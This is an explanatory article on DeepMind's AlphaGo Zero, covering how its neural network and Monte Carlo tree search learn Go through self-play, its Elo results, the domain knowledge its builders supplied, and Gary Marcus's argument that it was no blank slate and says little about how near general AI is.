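# How far off general AI is, and how to read headline results such as AlphaGo Zero

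## What is general AI, and what was AlphaGo Zero said to show about it?

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a system that can do, or learn to do, roughly all the intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about how well and how broadly a system must perform to qualify. AlphaGo Zero is a program that only plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, presented it in October 2017. The company reported that, by playing only against itself, the program had gone within days from making random moves to superhuman play, meaning it was stronger than the best human players. Several news reports treated this as a step towards machines with general abilities, and many readers took it as a sign that such machines were near.

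The argument for this conclusion is based on how the program learned, since all it could do was play a board game. The terms used in the debate make it easy to confuse how a program learns with what it can do.

### Narrow, general and strong AI

Narrow AI performs one task or one family of closely similar tasks. The South China Morning Post's *‘It’s able to create knowledge itself’*, a reprint of the Guardian's report on AlphaGo Zero, gives translating languages and recognising faces as examples. Narrow and general AI differ in the range of tasks they can perform, not in how well they perform them. A pocket calculator is better at long division than any person, but it is still extremely narrow. AlphaGo Zero is narrow too, since the finished program cannot play chess or explain in words why it chose a move.

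The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that over 100 independent experts helped to guide, uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that "can perform a wide variety of tasks". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), names chatbots as well-known examples and warns readers not to confuse general-purpose AI with AGI. Several systems could already perform a wide variety of tasks by early 2025, but that is much less demanding than performing the full range of tasks humans can. Journalists in 2017 had no such convention, and it is often hard to tell whether they used "general-purpose AI" to mean a program with several uses or a machine that could do nearly anything.

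"Strong AI" has two meanings. In popular use it is another name for general AI. The philosopher John Searle meant something else by it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, defined strong AI as the claim that an appropriately programmed computer "really is a mind", one that literally understands things. (His "weak AI" is not narrow AI either. It is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and he had no objection to it.)

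Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. He imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, with batches of Chinese writing and English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, based only on their shapes. People outside pass in questions about a story, and the rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Since he is doing just what a computer does when it runs a program, he concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of the man, his rules and his scraps of paper understands Chinese, even if the man alone does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

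Whoever is right about that, Searle assumes the ability from the start, because the answers in his story are perfect. Even if a machine could match people at every intellectual task, he would still deny that it had a mind. The question of how far off general AI is concerns ability, so we can look for evidence on it without settling whether any program understands what it is doing.

### Go, and programs that learn it

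In Go, two players, one playing black and one white, take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player who completely surrounds an opposing stone or connected group removes it from the board. The aim is to surround more territory than the opponent. Both players see the whole position, and luck plays no part.

A computer cannot master Go by examining every possible position. Each of the board's 361 points can be empty, black or white, which makes 3^361 arrangements. Tromp calculated in *The Number of Legal Go Positions* that the rules allow about 2.08 × 10^170 of these, or about 1.2%. For comparison, an American Go Association article on Tromp's work puts the number of atoms in the universe at 10^80. A machine that had examined 10^18 positions every second since the Big Bang would have examined fewer than 10^36 by now.

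So a strong player, human or machine, must judge which few moves deserve attention and who is ahead long before the game ends. A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but computers took much longer to master Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), the *Nature* paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, reports that programs combining search with rules chosen by people, rather than learned by the program, had reached strong amateur level.

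DeepMind's programs use neural networks to evaluate moves and positions. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Here, the input is a numerical description of the stones on the board, and the outputs are a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training adjusts the values a little at a time, over a great many examples, so that the outputs come closer to some target.

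The targets can come from people. For the first AlphaGo, DeepMind used more than 30 million moves from games between human experts, as Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported, to train a network to predict the expert's choice. This is supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it, rather than copying an expert. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* says AlphaGo Zero gained a point for a win and lost one for a defeat. Its games come from self-play, in which the program plays against itself. This gives it as much experience as the computers can generate, always against an opponent of its own standard.

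DeepMind produced four main versions of AlphaGo between 2015 and 2017. Their strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which is calculated from game results. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

| Version | Best-known result | Human games in training? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | Yes | 3,144 |
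| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, March 2016 | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat leading professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, published October 2017 | No | 5,185 |

The ratings come from a tournament that Silver and colleagues ran among the programs at five seconds a move. The usual Elo formula gives a player who leads by *d* points an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master gives it an expected score of about 87%, close to its result in a separate match with two-hour time controls, where it won 89 of 100 games.

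The better-known score of 100–0 comes from an earlier and smaller training run. After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero played the exact version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the conditions of the match in Seoul, and won every game. The two results are easy to confuse. Smithsonian magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* gave 100–0 as the score against Master, a much stronger opponent that actually won eleven games. Silver and colleagues report no match between AlphaGo Zero and a person. The program counts as superhuman because it beat programs that had beaten the best human players.

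### What DeepMind claimed

Silver and colleagues state their claim most boldly in the title, which includes the words "without Human Knowledge", and qualify it in the text. They describe learning "without human data, guidance, or domain knowledge beyond game rules" in the abstract, where domain knowledge means facts about a particular task, and repeat in the conclusion that the program had no knowledge of the domain "beyond basic rules". They call this *tabula rasa* (Latin for "blank slate") learning, meaning that it starts with no built-in knowledge of the subject. They also list the knowledge of Go that the program did use in the methods section.

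The researchers had practical reasons for training AlphaGo Zero without human games. Records of expert play can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and a system that copies experts may never surpass them. To test imitation, they trained a second network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. This is good evidence that imitation alone falls short in Go. It does not show that starting from human games is a handicap, because AlphaGo Master had started from them and also surpassed the professionals.

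Silver and colleagues are restrained about how widely their method applies, calling it "most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information", meaning games where one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides see everything. Neither the abstract nor the conclusion of their paper mentions general AI.

DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), made broader claims. David Silver, who led the research, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called the program "arguably the strongest Go player in history" and attributed its power to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They presented it as a critical step towards using AI on humanity's most important problems. They named protein folding, energy use and new materials, and said the benefits would follow if similar techniques worked there.

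Claims reported in the press tended to be less conditional. In Nextgov's *DeepMind Has a Bigger Plan for Its Newest Go-Playing AI* (2017), Hassabis described AlphaGo as a big step "towards building general purpose learning algorithms", and DeepMind claimed that the algorithm would suit a wide variety of problems with minor modifications. KPBS's *Computer Learns To Play Go At Superhuman Levels 'Without Human Knowledge'* (2017) carried a written statement from DeepMind that "nothing in the AlphaGo Zero algorithm is specific to the game of Go". DeepMind said it was already applying the algorithm to other problems and was confident of success in many domains, but KPBS added that the company had given no information about how those attempts were going.

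Hassabis's phrase was "general purpose learning algorithms", which are procedures for producing programs. Engineers might run the same procedure on Go, then on chess, then on a problem in chemistry, and get a narrow program each time, so only the procedure would be general. The distinction blurs somewhat if the definition of general AI includes what a system can *learn* to do, which is perhaps why so many people missed it. But a method that can produce many narrow programs, each after its own long training, is still some way from a single system that can turn to a new task as a person does.

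### What others made of it

News reports differed in how much they claimed AlphaGo Zero showed about general AI. *Google’s DeepMind unveils self-teaching AI software, AlphaGo Zero*, in Technology Magazine, made the most cautious claim, that DeepMind was "considerably closer" to creating general-purpose algorithms. The Guardian's report in the South China Morning Post went further and called the result a milestone on the road to "general-purpose AIs". It also reported Hassabis's belief that AlphaGo's descendants would be working alongside people as scientific and medical experts within a decade. Smithsonian magazine predicted a new generation of general-purpose AI, but only for fields that a computer can simulate well. *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017), in Quanta Magazine, made the largest claim, that the breakthrough "removes a primary limit on how smart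 machines can become".

If each new task requires new expert examples, or months of work by people who know the subject, then AI can spread only as fast as people can do that preparation, and it may never do much better than the experts it learns from. Removing the need for experts removes both limits. Anyone who thought these were the main obstacles to general AI had reason to be excited by AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. But it isn't clear that they were the main obstacles, and the result doesn't show how far off general AI is.

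Researchers outside DeepMind mostly admired the result but disagreed about how widely the method could apply. Satinder Singh of the University of Michigan, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, called it a "pure reinforcement learning success" in the Quartz article that Nextgov reprinted. Tim Salimans of OpenAI, a rival laboratory, thought it fair to call the method as general as the state of the art at the time, but said it was not general enough to apply directly to problems such as drug discovery, though it might be a first step. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington was more doubtful in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*. Go has defined rules, unlike a busy street with unpredictable pedestrians. Domingos also pointed out that the program's roughly five million practice games were "vastly more" than Lee Sedol had needed to become a champion.

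Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disputed the premise. He told the American broadcaster NPR, in the report that KPBS carried, that the programmers had put in little explicit knowledge of Go beyond the rules, but that their design drew on a good deal of implicit knowledge about how to build machines for problems like Go. To prove its claim, he said, DeepMind would have to show the algorithm building up knowledge from scratch on other kinds of problem, because otherwise it just had an algorithm that was really good at Go.

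The public discussion mixed three claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that AlphaGo Zero is superhuman at Go, which games against strong opponents can test. The second is that it became superhuman without human knowledge. Checking this requires going through the program and listing what its builders supplied, because match scores are not evidence either way. The third is that its success shows that general AI is near. This claim needs evidence that the method works on very different tasks, and some estimate of what else is missing.

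Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. AlphaGo Master won its sixty games with the help of human examples and handcrafted features, so a program can be superhuman without starting from a blank slate. Even if a program had learned Go from a perfectly blank slate, it would still be unclear whether the same method could handle work that has no exact rules or final score.

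## How does AlphaGo Zero learn to play Go?

Every stage of AlphaGo Zero's training depends on exact rules and a final score. The program combines a neural network, which evaluates a position in a single step, with a search, which uses the network to look ahead. It plays complete games against itself, using the search to choose every move. Training then adjusts the network so that its outputs come closer to the search's choices and the results of the games. The adjusted network guides the search in the next batch of games, which should be played slightly better, and the cycle repeats.

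### The network

Silver and colleagues write the network as a function:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position and θ stands for all the network's adjustable values. The output p is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output v estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). A v of 0.10 corresponds to a 55% chance of winning.

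The input s contains the stones now on the board, the seven positions before that, and whose turn it is. The network needs the earlier positions because Go forbids certain repetitions, which can't be detected from the current stones alone. The input passes through a stack of 20 or 40 blocks. Within a block, small filters combine the values in each 3-by-3 patch of the board. Later blocks combine the results of earlier ones, so they can respond to patterns that cover more of the board. Nearly all the blocks are "residual", meaning that they add their input to their output. The stack then divides into two short branches, one for p and one for v.

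### Choosing a move

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead procedure that explores promising moves more often and averages the evaluations it finds. For each move in a training game, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows moves it has already examined, always taking the one with the highest score, until it reaches a position that it has not yet evaluated.
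2. The network evaluates the new position once, and the search stores the probabilities p for the moves available there.
3. The search includes the new v in the average for every move on the path that led there, and adds one to each of those moves' visit counts.

"Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling. Other Go programs judged a position partly by playing fast, random games from it to the end, which Silver and Hassabis call "rollouts". AlphaGo Zero uses v instead.

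The score in step 1 has to balance two aims. The search should spend most of its time on moves that look good, but it shouldn't give up on a move because of one or two poor early evaluations. So each move's score is Q + U, where Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, and U is a bonus for moves it has rarely visited:

U = c × P × √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

P is the probability the network assigned to the move, N is the number of times the search has visited the move, and ΣN is the total number of visits to all the moves in the position. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

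Suppose a position has three legal moves, c is 1, and the search has made 100 visits, so √(ΣN) is 10.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.5 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 35 | 0.12 | 0.3 × 10 / 36 ≈ 0.08 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 10 / 6 ≈ 0.33 | 0.38 |

The next simulation tries C, even though it has the lowest average and the lowest probability, because the search has visited it only five times. If C's average stays at 0.05, the search visits it eight times in a row and then switches to B. If the first of those visits returned 0.95, an almost certain win, C's average would rise to 0.20. If it stayed there, C would get about 80 visits before the search returned to B. The search therefore spends little time on moves that keep looking poor and thoroughly examines moves that turn out well.

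When the simulations are over, the program converts each move's visit count, N, into a search probability, π, using the formula π ∝ N^(1/τ). For the first 30 moves of a training game, τ is 1, so the program plays a move with 900 visits nine times as often as a move with 100, which makes the games varied. After that, τ is close to zero, so the program plays the most-visited move. In training, the program also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search has some chance of trying any legal move.

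### Learning from the games

A game ends when both players pass, when the losing side's prospects are so poor that the program resigns, or when it reaches 722 moves. The result is z, which is +1 for every position in which the player to move went on to win and −1 for every position in which that player went on to lose. Each position in the game then becomes a training example, made up of s, π and z. Training changes θ so as to reduce a quantity known as the loss:

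l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If v was 0.10, the term is 0.9², or 0.81, if the player won and 1.1², or 1.21, if the player lost.

The middle term compares the network's probabilities with the search's. It multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the results and reverses the sign. In the three-move example, the network's probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the search had stopped after 100 visits, its probabilities would have been 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the middle term would be 0.92. With those search probabilities, the lowest value the term could take is 0.82, when the network's probabilities equal the search's.

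The last term adds up the squares of all the values in θ and multiplies the sum by a constant, c = 0.0001 (not the same c as in the search formula). This term discourages extreme values, which helps prevent overfitting, where a network matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.

Each adjustment uses 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far, both using the search, and replaces it only if it wins more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about one time in fifty. The best network then generates the next 25,000 games. The test may not have been necessary, since AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), updates its network continually without one. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*,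 notes that AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero.

### Why the search can improve the network

A network can improve by copying a search that relies on the same network, because the search applies the network to many positions further into the game, which can reveal that the original probabilities were wrong. In the three-move example, the network gives A the highest probability. If the three averages stayed as they are, 1,600 simulations would give about 900 visits to B, 600 to A and 100 to C. At those counts, all three scores are about 0.13. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the visit counts, with enough simulations, approach the proportions that make every move's score equal. B therefore ends up with the most visits, and training shifts the network's probabilities towards it. When a similar position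 comes up again, the search starts from better probabilities and can use its simulations to look further.

Computer scientists call this policy iteration. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it. In AlphaGo Zero, the results of the games evaluate the policy and the search improves it. Grill and colleagues (2020) showed in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* that the search approximately calculates the move probabilities that maximize expected value minus a penalty for departing from the network's own probabilities. The weight of the penalty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of simulations, so a longer search depends less on the network's first output and more on what it finds by looking ahead.

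*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that the search improves the policy only if its value estimates are accurate enough. At the start of training they are useless, because θ is random. The network can still learn from the results of games, since even a game of random moves ends with a score that the rules determine exactly. Presumably it first learns to judge positions near the end of a game, where little can still change, and the search then uses those judgements to evaluate positions a few moves earlier.

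The number of simulations also matters. Grill and colleagues report that performance drops significantly when there are few simulations compared with the number of possible moves, and *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* states that AlphaZero can fail to improve its network if the search doesn't visit every move available in the current position. AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations average more than four for each of the 362 possible moves, but the search divides them very unevenly.

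### The two training runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random play and without human intervention along the way.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Network | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Adjustments to the network | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match after training | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

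In the shorter run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, whereas AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. Earlier research had suggested that self-play could make a program's strength rise and fall or make it lose skills, but Silver and colleagues saw neither problem. The longer run produced a stronger player, but it used a larger network as well as more training, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

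AlphaGo Zero's 89 wins against AlphaGo Master agree with the 87% that their Elo ratings predict, since luck alone would typically move the total by three or so. (The authors' manuscript prints the Elo formula with *e* in place of 10, which would predict only 69%. That must be a slip, because the manuscript also equates a 200-point lead with a 75% chance of winning, and this is true only with 10.)

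The 100–0 score is a less precise measure of the gap, though it sounds more impressive. A player with a 600-point lead would win all 100 games about one time in twenty, and a player with a 1,000-point lead would do so nearly three times in four. AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Lee was therefore probably well above 600 points, but the score isn't enough to determine how far above. Rating programs mainly by their games against each other is also a problem because, according to Silver and colleagues, it produces unrealistically high numbers. They included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation to tie the scale to human play.

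### Where the strength comes from

A good deal of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from the design of its network, though the headlines were about self-play. AlphaGo Lee had one network for choosing moves and another for evaluating positions, and neither had residual blocks. To measure the effect of each change, Silver and colleagues trained four networks, one for each combination of the old and new designs, on the same two million games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. They then gave each network the same search and played them against each other. Residual blocks added over 600 Elo points. Combining the two networks into one added about 600 more, even though the combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves. Silver and colleagues attribute this second gain partly to faster computation, but mainly to the shared part of the network having to be useful for both tasks. All four networks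 learned from the same games, so the absence of human examples can't explain either gain.

AlphaGo Master's rating supports the same conclusion. Master had AlphaGo Zero's network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm, but it started from human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and rollouts. Its rating is 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee's and 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's. So most of the progress after the match with Lee Sedol came from changes that didn't require giving up human knowledge. It's unclear how much of the last 327 points came from giving it up, because the two programs may also have differed in other ways, such as training time.

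Comparing AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design that learned from human games tests the effect of the training data more directly. AlphaGo Zero beat this network within a day of training. In games between professionals, the human-trained network's first choice matched the move played 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days. But AlphaGo Zero's network was better at predicting who would win those games, with an average squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. This may help explain why it won, since the search depends heavily on good evaluations. However, the human examples came from amateur games, so a network that learned from stronger players might have done better.

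Removing the search makes the largest difference. Silver and colleagues tested the network from the longer run by itself, having it play the move it gave the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, 2,130 points below the full program. Plaat also says the search adds around 2,000 points. The network alone is a strong player, rated just below AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which had beaten the European champion. But it is almost 700 points below the program that beat Lee Sedol, and these ratings are not evidence that it could beat the best human players.

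Tree search without a network of this quality is weaker still. Silver and Hassabis give a rating of about 1,900 for Crazy Stone, one of the best-known earlier programs to use Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo Zero's superhuman strength depends on using the network and the search together, and the network became so good by training on the search's choices. During a game, the program uses what it learned in training and also examines a large number of possible continuations. It can do this only because the rules determine exactly what position each move will produce.

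More recent work suggests that training may not need search, at least in small games. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs for five board games, including Go on a 9-by-9 board. Their network estimates the value of each possible move directly. The training penalises sudden changes in the policy, because these can make self-play unstable, and rewards some variety in moves. Without search during training, the programs learned up to four times as efficiently as existing methods. Full-sized Go is a much larger game, so this doesn't show that AlphaGo Zero could have reached the same strength without its search.

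### What it discovered about Go

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people had worked out about Go over thousands of years. Silver and colleagues followed its progress partly through joseki, the standard corner sequences that serious players study. Five joseki common in professional games appeared in its self-play during the first three days. After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often began with a weak move. After 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play, and it later favoured a previously unknown variation.

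Whole games changed in a similar way. After three hours of training, the program concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours its play reflected the basics of territory, influence and "life and death" (whether a group of stones can avoid capture), and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several complicated fights at once. This is good evidence that self-play can lead to strategies that people also found, without any examples to copy, but weaker evidence that the program has anything like a player's concepts. For instance, the date given for each joseki is only the first time the sequence occurred in a game.

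AlphaGo Zero learned some parts of Go in a different order from people. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones, and the other player's attempts to save it form a staircase that may run diagonally across the whole board. Ladders are among the first things that human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them much later in its training. Facebook AI (2019) found that ELF OpenGo, its own program of the same kind, never fully mastered them. It noted that ladders require looking further ahead than many other sequences, and that human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead.

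A person can follow a ladder far ahead because nearly every move is forced and the pattern repeats. AlphaGo Zero has no procedure for ladders, so its search has to find the whole sequence one move at a time. Until the network gives the forced moves high probabilities, many simulations will explore other moves. Beginners learn about ladders in their first few lessons, so a program's overall rating is a poor guide to which skills it has.

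## What did people build into AlphaGo Zero?

DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, a few facts about the board's symmetry and a great deal of machinery for learning. They gave it no human games, opening moves or advice on strategy. Whether it learned "without human knowledge" depends on what counts as knowledge. The parts that would also be useful for tasks other than Go are the hardest to classify.

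### The knowledge DeepMind listed

Silver and colleagues list four kinds of domain knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero. They count anything that someone would have to replace before the program could learn another game in which players take turns and the current position contains everything that matters for the rest of the game.

The first thing people built into AlphaGo Zero was the rules of Go. The search uses them to list the legal moves, work out the position after each move, and score any line of play that reaches the end of the game. The network's input doesn't include the rules, so it has to learn from examples which groups of stones are in danger. But the program doesn't have to learn that surrounded stones leave the board, because the search calculates every capture exactly. Without the rules, it would have to learn to predict the effects of its own moves, and its mistakes would probably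 add up as it looked further ahead.

The second item is the method of scoring. When people finish a game, they usually agree which stones are certain to be captured and remove them without playing out the captures. A program that is still playing at random can't make that judgement. In training, AlphaGo Zero uses Tromp-Taylor scoring, which treats every stone left on the board as alive. A player's score is the number of their stones plus the number of empty points in areas that border only their stones. This gives a definite result even for a game of random moves, whereas human scoring methods aren't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. (DeepMind scored the matches against other programs by Chinese rules.)

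The input is also a 19-by-19 grid, like the board, so neighbouring points stay next to each other. If the network received the 361 points in an arbitrary order, it would have to learn from experience which points are adjacent, and captures depend on adjacency.

Finally, people noticed symmetries that follow from the rules of Go and wrote them into the program. A Go board looks the same in eight orientations: four rotations and the mirror image of each. Training uses all eight versions of every position, so each game provides up to eight times as many examples. During the search, the program also rotates or reflects each new position at random before the network evaluates it, which presumably helps average out errors that the network makes in only some orientations. The rules also treat the two colours alike, apart from komi, the points that White receives for moving second. The input therefore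 labels stones as the current player's or the opponent's, so what the network learns about attacking as Black also helps it attack as White.

Earlier Go programs typically had more than this built in. NeuroGo, which also learned from self-play, had a network designed around connections between stones, territory and "eyes" (empty points that a group encloses, which can protect it from capture). It reached only a weak amateur level. According to Silver and colleagues, all previous programs also had a rule against filling in their own eyes, usually a terrible move. AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid this from the results of its games.

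### The machinery that wasn't on the list

The search is the most important part that DeepMind built in but did not count as domain knowledge. AlphaGo Zero learned which moves to examine first, but programmers wrote the procedure for looking ahead, averaging its evaluations and choosing the most-visited move. Researchers had first introduced this procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, for Go.

People also built in convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every location, so it can recognise a pattern elsewhere after learning it in one corner. This greatly reduces how much it has to learn. One shared 3-by-3 filter has nine adjustable values, whereas linking every point of one 19-by-19 grid separately to every point of another would take 130,321. The design assumes that a pattern matters in the same way wherever it appears, which is only roughly true in Go because a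 group near the edge of the board is in a different situation from the same group in the centre.

The researchers also chose to show the network seven earlier positions, though one is enough to detect the most common kind of repetition that Go forbids. They also chose to add exploration noise in training and set the 55% test that a new network must pass.

The table sorts these parts into four kinds. "Statement of the problem" means what any player would need to know before a first game.

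| Part | Kind | On DeepMind's list? | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and legal moves | Statement of the problem | Yes | No |
| Tromp-Taylor scoring | Statement of the problem | Yes | No |
| 19-by-19 input | Statement of the problem | Yes | No |
| Rotation and reflection | Knowledge of Go | Yes | No |
| Colour symmetry | Knowledge of Go | Yes | No |
| Eight steps of board history | Statement of the problem, but the number is tuning | No | No |
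| Tree search | General learning machinery | No | No |
| Convolution | General learning machinery | No | No |
| Exploration noise | General learning machinery, but the amount is tuning | No | No |
| 55% promotion test | General learning machinery, but the threshold is tuning | No | No |
| Search settings | Tuning | No | Not in the training run; an automatic method fitted them beforehand |
| The network's adjustable values | Result of training | No | Yes, from a random start |

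DeepMind chose the search settings, including the constant that controls how much the search explores, by Bayesian optimization. This method tries some settings, fits a statistical model to the results and uses the model to pick the next settings to try. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018) describes how the developers of the original AlphaGo used it repeatedly, adjusting three to ten settings at a time. Before the match with Lee Sedol, this tuning raised the latest version's win rate in self-play games from 50% to 66.5%, or about 120 Elo points. That gain is useful but small compared with the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero.

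Silver and colleagues tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for the three-day run using a network from a preliminary run. They tuned them again for the 40-day run, using the network from the three-day run. Both runs started with a random network, but their search settings reflected earlier experience of Go. The three days in the headlines don't include the preliminary run.

An instructor at the University of Alberta asked in course notes whether AlphaGo Zero had started with the earlier AlphaGo's network values, and whether "tabula rasa" would be a fair description if it had. AlphaGo Zero's initial network values were random. Its settings could hold some knowledge of Go, but not much, because they were only a handful of numbers. Plaat notes that AlphaZero used the same settings, which suggests that they weren't very specific to Go.

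### The argument that AlphaGo Zero was no blank slate

Gary Marcus, who had disputed DeepMind's claim in the press, set out his objections in full the next year. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero together and calls them "AlphaStar". (DeepMind later gave that name to an unrelated program that plays the video game StarCraft II.) He begins with a formula:

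cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats for representing information, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. "Innate" means that the system has something without having learned it. The formula is a way of sorting the sources of an ability, and nobody can calculate anything with it. His argument then runs as follows:

1. What a system can do depends on all four of these.
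2. A true blank slate would have no innate representations or knowledge, and only a minimal algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting a network in response to rewards. The rest would come from experience.
3. AlphaGo Zero has much more than this. Its programmers supplied the tree search (part algorithm, part representation), the convolutional layers, the structure of the board, the rules, and a procedure for exploiting symmetry.
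4. An earlier DeepMind system, which learned to play Atari video games, had less built in and presumably couldn't have reached the same level at Go.
5. AlphaGo Zero therefore owes part of its success to its innate structure, and shows "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

Marcus is right that AlphaGo Zero was not a literal blank slate, but by his standard nothing that learns could be one. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm is best for every problem, and concludes that a can't be zero. He also cites work by Stuart Geman and colleagues showing that r can't be zero. If every learner fails this test, we learn little about AlphaGo Zero from its failure. It would be more useful to know how much people built in, and how closely it was tied to Go.

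The Atari system is a more helpful comparison because it shows that a program can learn some games with less. It received the pixels on the screen, the score, and the possible joystick and button moves. Its designers gave it no rules, no game-specific representations, no procedure for exploiting a game's symmetries and no tree search. It did use convolution, so it wasn't a blank slate either. Marcus suspects that DeepMind tried this system on Go, failed and didn't report the failure, but he gives no evidence. Even if he is right, the two systems differ in so many ways that the failure wouldn't show which missing part was responsible.

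AlphaGo Zero provides better evidence that search matters, since the finished program loses 2,130 Elo points without it. This supports the view that part of the program's success came from a procedure people wrote. It doesn't show that the procedure was needed during training, and later work by Ota and colleagues suggests that programs for smaller games can be trained without it.

Marcus also points to the people who did the work. Most of the paper's seventeen authors knew Go well, ten had worked on the paper that introduced the first AlphaGo, and one was Fan Hui, the European champion. This is reason to doubt that a team that knew nothing about Go would have produced the same design. But the paper's contributions statement lists Fan Hui among those who built the evaluation framework and those who managed and advised on the project, not among those who designed the learning algorithm or the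 search. His advice may have mattered, but there's no record of what it was.

Marcus also argues that AlphaGo Zero is in some ways more dependent on innate structure than people are. A person can learn a new game from an explanation, try to lose on purpose, or move to a board of a different size without starting again. For AlphaGo Zero, programmers have to write in the rules of each game. Its network is also tied to one size of board because the final layers are built for exactly 361 points, even though the convolutional filters could work on a grid of any size. So people gave the program less Go strategy than a human student gets from a teacher, but they had to do more to set up the problem.

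Marcus calls it "indisputable" that DeepMind removed less human knowledge than it claimed, and that it would be unlikely to do as well if it removed the rest, though the second point is a prediction. He admits that his other conclusion, that AI in general needs more innate machinery, is weaker, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of innate knowledge help across many different problems.

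He proposes ten candidates for what to build in, including representations of objects, causality, and a capacity for weighing costs against benefits. AlphaGo Zero clearly has one of them, translational invariance (treating a pattern the same way wherever it appears), which convolution provides approximately. Its search tree is arguably another, since the list includes structured representations. The program's success therefore supports building in something, but gives little reason to build in the other eight.

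### How much needs to be innate?

Marcus first presented his list in a debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who worked at New York University and Facebook. The debate took place on 5 October 2017, two weeks before Silver and colleagues published their paper, so LeCun's remarks there were not a reply to criticism of AlphaGo Zero. According to the announcement by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, LeCun thought that general mechanisms for learning from the environment would matter most. Marcus thought that systems that relied on these mechanisms would be limited unless they had much more innate machinery for particular domains.

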